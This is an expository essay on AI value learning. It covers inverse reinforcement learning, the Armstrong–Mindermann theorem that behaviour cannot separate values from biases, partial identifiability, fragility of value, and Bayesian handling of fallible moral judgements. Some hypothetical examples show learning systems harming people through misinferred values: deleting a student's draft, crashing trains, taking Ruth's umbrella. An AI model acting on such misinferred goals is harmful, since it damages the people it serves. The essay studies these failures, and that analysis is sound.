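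A designer could therefore lower the prior of any rule whose exceptions have no such explanation. Zhao points out that most of us, even on reflection, accept some unexplained distinctions, such as the one between doing harm and allowing it, and a strict penalty would also lower the prior of rules that use them. Explanations have to stop somewhere, so the designer must decide which moral considerations need no further support.

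## Separating values from mistakes when learning from behaviour

In the hospital example, the designers set the likelihoods by assuming that each verdict had a 10% chance of error. A system that learns from what people do also needs likelihoods, but these are harder to choose because people often fail to act on their values. A patient who skips her tablets may not want to take them, or she may want to and forget. The system can't calculate how probable an action is under any hypothesis about people's values without assuming something about how well people act on them.

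### Inferring a reward from what someone does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain somebody's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. The largest practical use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is in Google Maps. Its engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Routes chosen with this function were 16–24% better on the engineers' measure of quality.

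Many IRL methods assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose better actions more often:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards discounted, and σ measures the noise. If two roads differ in value by 2 and σ is 1, a commuter takes the better one 88% of the time.

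Rawat and Rust show that economists use the same formula but derive it differently. Economists assume that people always pick their best option but have passing tastes that an observer cannot see. Machine learning researchers often read the formula as describing someone who makes random mistakes, and makes fewer of them when more is at stake. The two interpretations predict the commuter's choices equally well, but when she takes the other road, the economists' interpretation implies that she wanted to, while the other implies that she made a mistake.

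Neither reading allows for mistakes that follow a pattern. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She underestimated the work, as people usually do. A system that models this bias can correct for it, but one that models the wrong bias may do worse than one that models none. For example, a system that assumes she overvalues immediate rewards may infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

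### Four explanations of a missing umbrella

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a system could work out a person's values and biases together, without assuming either in advance. They describe a person by two functions. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, a complete list of what the person does in each situation. The planner captures all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π when p(R) = π.

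Suppose Ruth takes her umbrella on rainy mornings when it hangs by the door, but leaves without it when it is in the cupboard. Most people would say that she wants to stay dry and forgets what she cannot see. At least three other combinations of what she wants and how she decides fit her behaviour just as well.

| Pair | What she wants when it is by the door | What she wants when it is in the cupboard | How she acts |
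|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | To take it | To take it | She does what she wants unless she forgets |
| Rational | To take it | To leave it | She always does what she wants |
| Perverse | To leave it | To take it | She always does the opposite of what she wants |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Nothing | She acts this way whatever she wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann construct the last three pairs, which they call degenerate, for any policy. For the rational pair, they give a score of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and use a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate score. For the perverse pair, they reverse the scores and have the planner pick the lowest. For the indifferent pair, they set every score to zero and have the planner return the observed policy whatever the reward.

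A machine designed to help Ruth would act differently under each explanation. Under the sensible one, it would fetch the umbrella from the cupboard, and under the rational one, it would leave her alone. Under the perverse one, it would also fetch the umbrella from the cupboard, but would take it away if it was by the door. Watching her for another year wouldn't show which explanation is right, because all four pairs already predict everything she does.

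Their Theorem 1 generalises the example by showing that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof is one line, since p can return π for every reward. This is a "no free lunch" theorem, meaning no method of inference can succeed without assumptions about the problem.

In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

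where the sum runs over all planners. The likelihood therefore contains a prior of its own, P(p), and has no value until somebody supplies it. Every compatible pair gives the observed policy a probability of 1, so the ratios between their probabilities stay where the designers set them. The same thing happened to the hospital's rules K and S, but one verdict on a patient without relatives could separate those two. No observation of Ruth's behaviour can separate the pairs in the table.

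Someone might hope that the machine could hedge, and find a policy that does tolerably well whatever Ruth wants. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Everitt and colleagues that limits this hope. Regret is the difference between the reward the best policy would have earned and the reward the chosen policy earns. For any policy π,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

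If the machine must either fetch the umbrella or not, either choice could score −1 when the other would have scored 1, a regret of 2. Tossing a coin lowers the worst expected regret to 1, the lowest possible by this theorem.

### Simplicity does not identify the sensible pair

Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 7 counts against solving this problem with a simplicity prior, which halves a pair's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that produces it. They prove that the three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with the policy.

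To prove it, they take the simplest compatible pair and apply its planner to its reward, which yields the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The constant c is the most that such conversions can add to a program's length. It depends on the programming language, and they give no value for it. They call a language reasonable if its c seems intuitively low enough, and admit that the result is false in contrived languages, such as one where the sensible pair has a one-character name.

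Proposition 8 concerns the reverse of the sensible pair, in which Ruth wants to get wet but behaves exactly like a forgetful person who wants to stay dry. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back leaves the behaviour unchanged, so this pair is also within c bits of the sensible one.

Both propositions are proved, but how much they should worry a designer depends on c. If c is 3, each degenerate pair has at least an eighth of the simplest pair's prior weight. If c is 20, which a single line of code could easily require, each might have only a millionth. The propositions leave open whether the sensible pair is among the simplest. If it is, it could still have most of the weight.

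Armstrong and Mindermann think it isn't among the simplest, but they offer this only as a conjecture, supported by three arguments:

- A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine.
- People disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument.
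- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple method of reading values off behaviour for a very long time, and have not found one.

The argument from anchoring shows that a sensible pair is complicated, but the policy is complicated too, because it contains the same biases. The relevant measure is how many bits the sensible pair needs beyond the policy. The argument from disagreement is directly relevant here, because if the same behaviour allows several explanations, picking one takes extra information, though nobody has estimated how much.

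Suppose the conjecture is right, the sensible pair is a hundred bits longer than the degenerate ones, and a value-learning machine adds up rewards weighted by probability, as Bostrom's agent does. The sensible pair then has almost no influence, and the indifferent pair contributes zero. The rational and perverse pairs have opposite rewards, so the machine follows whichever is more probable. It would leave Ruth alone or take the umbrella from her door depending on whether its programming language had a shorter expression for "highest" or for "lowest".

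Changing the measure of simplicity does not remove the difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs remain simple when the measure also counts running time, if planners can read a reward function's code. Penalising only complicated rewards or only complicated planners does not help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the other two have very simple planners.

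### What people assume about one another

Ruth's neighbours would agree at once that she forgot her umbrella. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from such agreement that people share assumptions about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and say that people cannot have learned them from observation alone, because the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines.

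The theorem supports only part of this. It shows that people's judgements about one another go beyond the observed behaviour, but their agreement could have several causes. Ruth's neighbours have forgotten umbrellas themselves and remember wanting to stay dry. A machine watching from outside lacks this evidence. The neighbours still have to assume that Ruth resembles them, which her behaviour alone cannot confirm. Where a designer could get such assumptions is a separate problem, but several researchers have tried to manage with very few.

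### Learning biases across many tasks

Someone who plans the same way on many tasks reveals more about her biases than she could on one. Shah and colleagues point out that this alone is not enough to separate her biases from her values, because a person who maximises a reward on every task behaves exactly like one who minimises the opposite reward. They therefore tried two further assumptions: that the system knows the person's reward on some of the tasks, and that the person is close to rational.

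They tested both on simulated agents moving through 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each type also had a noisy version. Each learner inferred the rewards from the agents' behaviour. The researchers then measured what share of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred rewards. They also tested how well each learner predicted the agents' moves on new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

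| Learner | Share of maximum reward, average over all agents | Correct predictions for the perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

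The learner in the last row made the best predictions but inferred almost worthless rewards. This experimental result parallels Theorem 1, in that a system can predict people very well while being wrong about what they want. Starting the same learner from a rational planner raised the reward from 2.6% to 86.4%.

Learning the biases did better on average than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network used in place of the planner introduced errors. For an agent that planned perfectly, an exact model of planning recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learner trained with some known rewards recovered 86.9%. All the agents were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that real people probably have different biases on different tasks.

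*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumption that a person is nearly rational with the assumption that she is still learning to get what she wants. This means either that her average loss relative to the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero, or that her choices approach noisy rationality over time. The paper proves that some methods can learn her preferences under these conditions, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. Assuming that people get better at pursuing their goals is more plausible than assuming they are already good at it, but someone who steadily got worse at pursuing the opposite goals would behave the same way.

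A known bias can even help a system infer what someone values. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole wherever the larger reward lies, so her choice reveals nothing about which reward she prefers. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so her choice reveals where it is. But the system can infer this only if it already knows she is an optimist.

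### Evidence other than actions

Ruth might arrive at work soaked and say that she wishes she had remembered her umbrella. In practice, this would nearly settle whether she got wet by mistake or by choice, but a system that learns from what she says has to assume that she usually says what she means. A person who wanted to get wet and always said the opposite of what they wanted would have made the same remark.

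The standard way of combining different kinds of feedback makes this assumption explicit. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats comparisons, demonstrations, praise and even switching a robot off as choices from a set of options, each of which stands for some course of events. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the scheme to six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections. The probability that a person gives feedback c is proportional to

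exp(β × r(ψ(c)))

where ψ(c) is the course of events that c stands for, r is its reward and β is the person's rationality. Only the product of β and r appears in the formula. If β is −1 and every reward changes sign, the probabilities do not change, so the perverse person fits every kind of feedback as well as the rational one. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) requires β to be at least zero, which excludes the perverse person. This is a normative assumption, and a very reasonable one, but no feedback could have established it. The product also conceals how strongly people want things. Somebody with weak wants who chooses carefully (β = 2, r = 1) gives the same feedback as somebody with strong wants who chooses carelessly (β = 1, r = 2). A system that has to divide a scarce good between them needs to know which is which.

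Designers could also look at how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice calls Bob's bet at poker, holding cards that only one unlikely hand could beat. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She makes the same call either way, but she reaches it by different reasoning, calling in the first case because she expects to win and in the second because she expects to lose.

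Evidence of this kind could separate pairs that no behaviour can separate, so it's a better reply than collecting more statements. But somebody must still decide which process in Alice's brain represents her chance of winning and which represents her aim, and neurons don't have labels like the variable names that can help someone read a computer program.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* is more optimistic, because it proposes to infer unknown values from known ones. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes vaccination helps, she probably values being vaccinated. A system that could make such inferences would need to observe much less. But the inference assumes Miriam wants the means to her ends, and under a perverse planner it would give the opposite result at every step.

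### An informed prior over people

A designer can accept the theorem and give a very low prior to the hypotheses that people are perverse or indifferent. If she gives the perverse pair a prior of one in a million and the sensible pair 0.9, Ruth's behaviour will not change the ratio, so the machine will fetch Ruth's umbrella. Armstrong and Mindermann would accept this, since a prior like this is what they mean by a normative assumption. They hope a few mild assumptions of this kind will let a system learn the rest from data.

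Such a prior is harder to defend by evidence alone. Some psychologists explain biases as sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited time and energy, and one could use their theories to judge which planners humans are likely to have. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they are not. Evolution also selects only for behaviour. An animal that wanted to starve and always did the opposite of what it wanted would eat as well as any other, so natural selection gives no reason to think that such animals are rarer than ordinary ones. We are surely right to think they are rarer, but we have to assume this before looking at the evidence.

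### What remains open when the planner is known

Even if the designers knew exactly how Ruth plans, her behaviour would fix her reward function only in part. Researchers call this partial identifiability. Some of it is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which options she prefers. A more serious form appears in a theorem that *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes to earlier work by economists and computer scientists. If a noisily rational person discounts each later step by a factor β and has the reward function r, then for any function Φ of her situation s, the reward function

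r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β × E[Φ(s′)]

produces exactly the same behaviour, where s′ is the situation that follows. Along any course of action, what Φ adds at one step cancels against what it subtracts at the step before, so every plan gains the same total. No amount of data about her behaviour in that environment can tell r from r′.

Suppose a woman doesn't care whether she is at home or in hospital, so r is always zero. Let β be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in hospital and 0 at home. Under r′, the reward is −9 for entering hospital, 1 for each further day there, and 10 for choosing to go home. She is indifferent between all her plans under both functions. Then the hospital starts sending everyone home automatically after one day, so she no longer chooses when to leave. Entering now has a total value of −9 + 0.9 × 1 = −8.1 under r′ and still zero under r. A system that had learned r′ would advise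 her to stay away from hospital, even though she doesn't care whether she goes.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to much more general situations and actions, and adds that behaviour gives no information about rewards in situations the person never reaches. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an agent's model of the world, like its rewards, can be only partly identified from its behaviour. Ruth's behaviour therefore leaves her beliefs uncertain, and she may have left her umbrella because she thought the rain would stop.

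Rewards of this kind, unlike Ruth's planner, become clearer if the system can watch a rational person in enough different environments. In the meantime, most methods pick one reward function that fits and treat it as correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed model of choice is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's own. The output does not show that the model was wrong.

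Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every reward function that fits the feedback (the "feasible set") and choosing whatever does best in the worst case. Each new piece of feedback can only shrink the set. If the remaining functions rate one treatment between 2 and 6 points better than another, the system should answer 4, which is wrong by at most 2. When the worst case is still too bad, the designers need more feedback or must accept a weaker guarantee.

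This is more honest than picking a function arbitrarily, and it needs no prior over rewards. But it does need an assumption about the planner, because feedback excludes rewards only if we assume that the person chose optimally, with a known amount of noise, or within a known distance of the best option. Without such an assumption, every reward function is in the feasible set by Theorem 1, and the worst case is as bad as the regret theorem allows.

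### How small errors can matter

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a small error in the learned values can do as much harm as possible, so a designer cannot accept some error on the assumption that it will do little harm. They consider an agent whose values pass some test of closeness to human values and which then optimises the world with growing power. They call the agent's values catastrophic if human value falls to the worst available level in the limit, however the agent optimises.

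In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. People assign a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 to only one of them turning, 0.4 to only the other turning, and 0 to both turning, because the trains then crash. The agent assigns the same values to the first three outcomes but a value of 1 to the crash, so it crashes the trains. One theorem shows that if people value some outcomes in a finite set more than others and consider none perfect, catastrophic values can pass the test whenever it allows disagreement about even one outcome. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, so agreement on all but one in a million is not enough.

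When outcomes vary continuously, catastrophic values can pass however strict the test is, because the agent's values can match ours everywhere except in a tiny region around the worst outcome, which the agent values very highly. Another theorem covers an agent that cares about everything people care about but trades those things off differently. For example, a restaurant's agent that values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction entirely. This matters for the feedback formula because the formula did not determine how strongly people want things.

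Cross and colleagues say they have proved only that such values exist, not that training is likely to produce them, and that the spike is not a natural value function. Calculating how likely training is to produce such values would require a prior over the values an agent might end up with. They consider a simplicity prior, and note that the result would depend on the choice of universal machine.

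The theorems also assume that the agent optimises without limit. The paper recommends designs that limit optimisation, such as a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-rated share of its options. If the options are the combinations of twenty switches and the agent misjudges one combination, picking from its top 1% would lead it to choose that combination about once in 10,000 times. Limiting optimisation may be a more realistic aim for a value learner with an imperfect prior than removing every error.

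### Whether the gap between "is" and "ought" reaches the prior

David Hume observed that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of this. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies Hume's point to value learning in general. The same recorded choice may come from a deep commitment, a whim, following the crowd, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence the machine.

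Spizzirri considers the reply that designers can assume a moral framework and use data to fill in the details. Assistance games take this approach, with a machine that treats a person's utility function as unknown and learns about it by interacting with her. Spizzirri answers that the gap then applies to the prior over utility functions, and that no record of behaviour can justify this prior. He also argues that assuming people's values form a utility function at all is a moral commitment. He thinks the assumption is false because some values have no common measure.

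His case is a philosophical argument, not a proof, and he grants that somebody may yet find a method that avoids it. The claim about the prior is its strongest part. Facts can change the probabilities a Bayesian learner assigns to moral conclusions without entailing those conclusions, but only through likelihoods, such as the hospital's 0.9, that connect what people say to what is right. The designers supplied those likelihoods before any evidence arrived. This does not mean that every prior is equally good, and Chappell made a similar point about induction.

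Hume's point matters most when the hypotheses are about what is right. There is arguably a fact about what Ruth wants, but even with a complete account of what everyone wants, the system would still need a reason to conclude that people want the right things.

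## Using moral judgements as evidence without fitting their errors

The hospital's system treats a supervisor's verdict on a lie as evidence about what is right. Many philosophers have held that nothing anyone observes can support or undermine a basic moral principle, so this step needs a defence. It is also risky because supervisors make mistakes, and a system that follows their verdicts too closely will learn those mistakes.

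### What can count as evidence

In 1977 the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people cannot test moral principles out in the world as they test scientific ones. As McGrath (2025) reads him in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, Harman accepted that anyone with a moral outlook can simply see that an act is wrong, and that this observation can count for or against a moral theory. He denied only that observing non-moral events can count for or against one.

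On his view, a value-learning system is badly placed to use moral judgements as evidence. It receives a supervisor's "wrong" as a piece of text, which is a non-moral event, and it has no settled moral outlook through which to see anything more.

Peter Railton holds, against Harman, that social unrest is evidence that a society is unjust. If he is right, observing unrest can support a moral claim, because injustice helps to explain the unrest. McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, questions Harman's assumption that evidence confirms a claim only when the claim explains the evidence. She argues that without this assumption we can agree that moral principles face the same kind of test as scientific ones. The assumption fails for barometers, since a falling barometer confirms that a storm is coming even though the storm doesn't explain the reading, and low pressure explains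 both. Bayesians don't need the assumption, because they count evidence as confirming a hypothesis whenever the evidence is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

In an example from McGrath's book *Moral Knowledge*, retold in Wilkinson's (2021) review of the same name, Ted thinks same-sex relationships are wrong, then discovers that his co-worker Fred, whom he considers a good person, is in one. Suppose Ted was 80% sure of his moral view, and thinks a person as good as Fred is five times as likely to be in a same-sex relationship if such relationships are permissible as if they are wrong. His odds that they are wrong fall from 4:1 to 4:5, and his confidence falls to 44%.

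Phillips (2020), in another review titled *Moral Knowledge*, finds this argument persuasive. He adds that a bare outline of such a case does not settle what Ted should conclude, and Ted might reasonably think less of Fred instead. The discovery bears on the moral question only because Ted assumes that good people seldom do serious wrong. Phillips also thinks the argument leaves part of the traditional view intact. Basic moral truths may not depend on the facts about Fred or anyone else, just as a sum does not depend on what a calculator displays, even though the display is evidence about the sum.

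Wilkinson objects that Ted has not observed anything moral. Fred's conduct shows what Fred believes, and Ted defers to him as he might to a friend's spoken advice. People can pass on any kind of knowledge this way, including logical truths that nobody could learn by observation. The objection may weaken McGrath's larger thesis, but it matters little to the designer of a value-learning system, since testimony is nearly all the evidence such a system receives. The designer still has to specify how reliable that testimony is.

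She also has to know whether the testimony is about particular events or types of case. McGrath points out that when philosophers speak of judgements about cases, they usually mean types of case. For example, the verdict that it would be wrong for a surgeon to save five patients by harvesting one healthy person's organs is a narrow general principle, not a judgement about an actual surgeon. By contrast, witnessing a particular event can convince someone that a kind of behaviour they had always thought harmless is wrong. If supervisors judge written descriptions, they are judging types, so one mistaken verdict is a mistake about every patient who fits the description.

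### Moral theories as curves

A scientist can always fit a curve through every measurement on a graph, as long as no two points conflict, by adding enough adjustable terms to the curve's equation. But measurements contain errors, and a curve that passes through every point fits those errors too. This is called overfitting, and it usually makes the curve worse at predicting new points than a smoother curve that misses some of the old ones.

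Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, compares moral theorizing to curve fitting. The data points are people's intuitions about what is right in particular circumstances, and the curves are sets of moral principles. Each hypothesis competing for probability pairs a curve with an error process, an account of how the data come to deviate from the curve, much as Armstrong and Mindermann paired each reward with a planner.

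Much like Zhao, Hanson argues that people with the same intuitions reach different theories because they expect different amounts of error and simplicity. He adds that expecting larger errors tends to favour the simpler of two curves. Large errors scatter the points so much that a real bend becomes hard to tell from noise.

Hanson suspects that our intuitions about health care are especially unreliable, so he suggests fitting principles to judgements from other areas and then applying them to health care. The hospital's designers would then give little weight to judgements about lying to patients and rely on judgements about lying elsewhere. Hanson notes that distrust of intuitions might, but need not, lead someone to a very simple theory such as utilitarianism.

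Beckstead (2013), who credits Hanson with the idea, argues that moral intuitions are literally data, and that credences in moral theories should respond to them as credences in scientific theories respond to measurements. The more error people expect in their intuitions, the more they should rely on their priors. He supports this with two extreme cases. If God were dictating the answers, a theory that contradicted even one of them would be refuted. If a measuring device always displayed "6", its readings would be worthless and we would have to rely entirely on our priors.

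Beckstead concludes that philosophers give single counterexamples too much weight. He has seen people reject utilitarian accounts of value mainly because they feel that no number of headaches could be worse than a death. Suppose the rest of the evidence makes a theory twenty times as probable as its rivals combined, and then an intuition from a source that is right 60% of the time contradicts the theory and agrees with the rivals. The odds drop from 20 to 1 to about 13 to 1, so the theory still has a probability of 0.93.

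Beckstead gives more weight to some counterexamples, such as one from Derek Parfit. In Hell One, a number of people suffer terribly. Hell Two contains the same people and many more who suffer slightly less. A theory that ranks outcomes by average well-being puts Hell Two above Hell One. Its supporters had been thinking about people whose lives go well and did not foresee this result, and nearly everyone is confident that adding miserable lives is bad. Beckstead thinks a counterexample with all these features can often defeat a theory. Testing a theory on a case unlike those used to build it is also what makes a new measurement valuable in science.

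Many philosophers would say that ethics is a priori, meaning that people discover moral truths by thought alone, and that methods for handling noisy measurements therefore do not apply to it. Beckstead doubts that ethics is a priori, but replies that the methods work even in mathematics, the clearest example of an a priori subject. Suppose a student cannot prove that every differentiable function is continuous, but has a fallible way of checking individual functions. (Roughly, a function is differentiable if its graph has a definite slope everywhere, and continuous if the graph has no jumps.) Her confidence in the generalization should depend on how plausible it was to start with and how often her checks go wrong. If a check fails 20% of the time, and about 80 of 100 independent checks on one function come out "continuous", she can be almost certain that the function is continuous. Repeating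 the checks helps little if they all go wrong for the same reason.

Beckstead admits that nobody has a fully satisfactory theory of Bayesian reasoning about mathematics. The problem is that the stronger form of coherence requires certainty about every necessary truth, a requirement the hospital's designers also had to set aside. His reply still seems sound as far as it goes. But a designer has no proven moral answers to compare with her supervisors' judgements, whereas a student of mathematics can usually find out how often her checks fail by comparing them with proofs.

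### Overfitted moral models

Powers concludes in *Moral Overfitting* that philosophers do not guard against fitting the errors in moral judgements. The argument starts by distinguishing moral laws from moral models. A moral law helps to make an act wrong, while a moral model uses descriptive facts about a case to predict whether the act is wrong. A model can be useful even if it simplifies or is partly false. Biologists, for example, have no law of nature for cell membranes, but they have a model that predicts what can enter a cell. Similarly, someone who thinks the right act is whichever one in fact does the most good cannot see the future, so she might use "do what you can foresee will do the most good" as a model. A model can also be enough for a hospital, since its patients need correct verdicts more than they need the ultimate moral law.

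The data for a moral model are pairs of a case description and the verdict the modeller wants the model to return. Powers illustrates overfitting with Kant, whose principle that we must treat humanity in every person as an end, and never merely as a means, does not mention gender. Yet Kant accepted the superiority of husbands over wives. Powers describes the result as a general principle with an extra parameter that fits it to the prevailing opinion that there was nothing wrong with unequal marriage. Powers does not claim to know how Kant reasoned.

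Powers finds four faults in such a model. First, the added clause is ad hoc, and a modeller who will add one for any awkward verdict deserves little credit when the model matches the verdicts. Second, the model implies connections that do not exist, as a curve drawn through random points does, because it treats the subjection of wives as if some reason made it innocent. Third, it predicts badly, since a clause that excuses inequality in marriage will also excuse it in pay and public life. Fourth, it does not help identify bad data, whereas a principle too rigid to accommodate the verdict on marriage would have given Kant a reason to question that verdict.

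The last fault matters most for a machine that has to learn from fallible people, but the example does not show how to recognise an ad hoc clause. Powers also wants a model to imply that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. Somebody who started from "save as many lives as possible" would have to add a clause to get this result, and Powers does not find that addition suspicious. Yet the two clauses look statistically alike. We object to Kant's because we think gender is irrelevant to authority in a marriage, which is a moral judgement. Powers agrees that the most straightforward criticism of Kant's model is that its verdict is wrong.

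Contemporary ethics may also fit its theories to mistaken judgements. When a principle about runaway trolleys has an unwelcome implication in a new case, philosophers usually change the principle. Powers counted 25 cases under "trolley problem" in the index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm, many with variations. Writers on moral responsibility and self-defence also revise their theories to suit elaborate cases. Every revision might be correct, but Powers thinks it more likely that some fit errors in judgement, and knows of no accepted practice in ethics for preventing this.

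Scientists have several safeguards that transfer poorly:

- They can set some data aside, build a model from the rest, and test it on what they kept back. Powers doubts that ethicists have enough good data to spare, or a principled way of choosing which to hold back.
- They can prefer the simpler of two equally good models. Powers accepts simplicity as a tiebreaker but observes that two moral models are rarely equal in every other respect, and a more complex one may explain more.
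- They can distrust a model that disagrees with most others. But moral models agree on the easy cases, and counting how many of them favour harming one person to save many would not settle a hard one.

A further difficulty underlies all three. Nobody can check a verdict on the trolley problem the way a forecaster can check a prediction of clouds, by looking at the sky.

The shortage of data is less serious for a value-learning system, which can collect thousands of judgements and hold some out for testing. But the held-out judgements contain errors too. A rule that has fitted independent errors will tend to do badly on them, while a rule that copies a mistake the supervisors share will still pass the test.

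Powers proposes restricting the cases to which we fit models. The restriction applies to the descriptions of cases, because telling people to use only correct verdicts would amount to telling them to get better at ethics. Powers recommends giving priority to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of moral evaluation. "Situations in which someone can harm one person to save many" generates both the original trolley case and the one in which a man must be pushed off a footbridge. It does not clearly generate Kamm's Tractor Case, in which a tractor also threatens the five people in the trolley's path, and the diverted trolley hits a person whose body stops the tractor. If a model gives a strange verdict there, the mistake may have been applying the model to that case. Powers gives no exact test of simplicity and allows that some untidy cases may turn out to be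 very important.

This advice needs care, because leaving out odd cases reduces the risk of fitting errors in them but may also remove the only cases on which two hypotheses disagree. In the hospital example, the twenty cases generated by the simple rule "lies to patients who have relatives" could not separate K, which condemns all lies to patients, from S, which makes an exception for patients without relatives. How simple the generating rule is also depends on the choice of language, as the simplicity of K and S did.

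### Twenty judgements and two exceptions

A Bayesian system has some protection against overfitting even without penalizing complicated theories in advance. Suppose the hospital's supervisors judge twenty lies, each told to a different kind of patient. They condemn eighteen and approve of two, one told to a patient with dementia and one to a patient about to have surgery. Under Rule K, all twenty lies are wrong, so the rule fits eighteen verdicts. Under a rival theory, lying is wrong except to two of the twenty kinds of patient, but the theory does not specify which two. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible pairs. The designers give K and the rival equal prior probabilities and divide the rival's share equally among the pairs.

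If each verdict has an independent 10% chance of error, the probability of all twenty verdicts under K is 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.0015, because K treats the two approvals as mistakes. If the rival's exceptions are exactly dementia and surgery, all twenty verdicts are correct, and their probability is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. This version of the rival makes the verdicts 81 times more probable than K does. Anyone who compared K only with this best-fitting version would conclude that the exceptions are real.

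But the rival did not say where the exceptions would fall. Its likelihood is an average over all the places it allowed:

P(E | rival) = Σ P(E | exceptions at pair j) × P(pair j | rival)

The table gives the fit of each kind of pair as a multiple of K's.

| Where the exceptions fall | Number of pairs | Verdicts counted as errors | Fit relative to K, 10% error | Fit relative to K, 2% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
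| On both approved lies | 1 | 0 | 81 | 2,401 |
| On one approved and one condemned lie | 36 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| On two condemned lies | 153 | 4 | 1/81 | 1/2,401 |
| Average over all pairs | 190 | | 0.63 | 12.8 |

With 10% error, the average is (81 + 36 + 153/81) / 190, or about 0.63, so the evidence favours K by about 1.6 to 1. The rival started with the same probability as K but ends up less probable because it spread that probability over 190 possibilities, 189 of which fit no better than K. Statisticians call this effect the Bayesian Occam's razor.

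With 2% error, two mistakes in twenty verdicts are much less likely, and the best-placed exceptions fit 49² = 2,401 times better than K. The average over all 190 possible pairs of exceptions is (2,401 + 36 + 153/2,401) / 190, or about 12.8, so the rival is favoured by about 13 to 1. The rival and K are equally favoured at an error rate of about 7.5%.

When the system next considers lying to a patient with dementia, it assigns a probability of 0.32 to the lie being permissible if its designers assumed a 10% error rate, and 0.92 if they assumed 2%. Both versions are coherent and have the same verdicts and the same priors over moral rules. The averaging is automatic, but its result depends on an error rate that somebody has to supply. Since an error here means a departure from what is right, this rate is a substantive assumption about how well people judge moral questions.

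The twenty verdicts cannot establish the error rate independently, because the estimate depends on which hypothesis is true. If K is true, the supervisors made two mistakes in twenty, which suggests a rate of about 10%. If the best-placed exceptions are real, they made none. Designers who cannot decide could give each error rate a probability of one half and have the system average over the rates too. The rival is then favoured by about 2.5 to 1. This is more honest than picking one rate, but the two rates and their equal weights are still assumptions.

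A designer might try to measure the error rate by asking the same supervisor about the same lie twice. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of error, the two answers would differ 18% of the time, compared with about 4% for an error rate of 2%. Even experts may be inconsistent. Beckstead cites experiments by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which professional philosophers' verdicts on moral cases depended on the order in which they read them. But the method detects only errors that vary between answers, so it would miss those of a supervisor who is consistently wrong about dementia.

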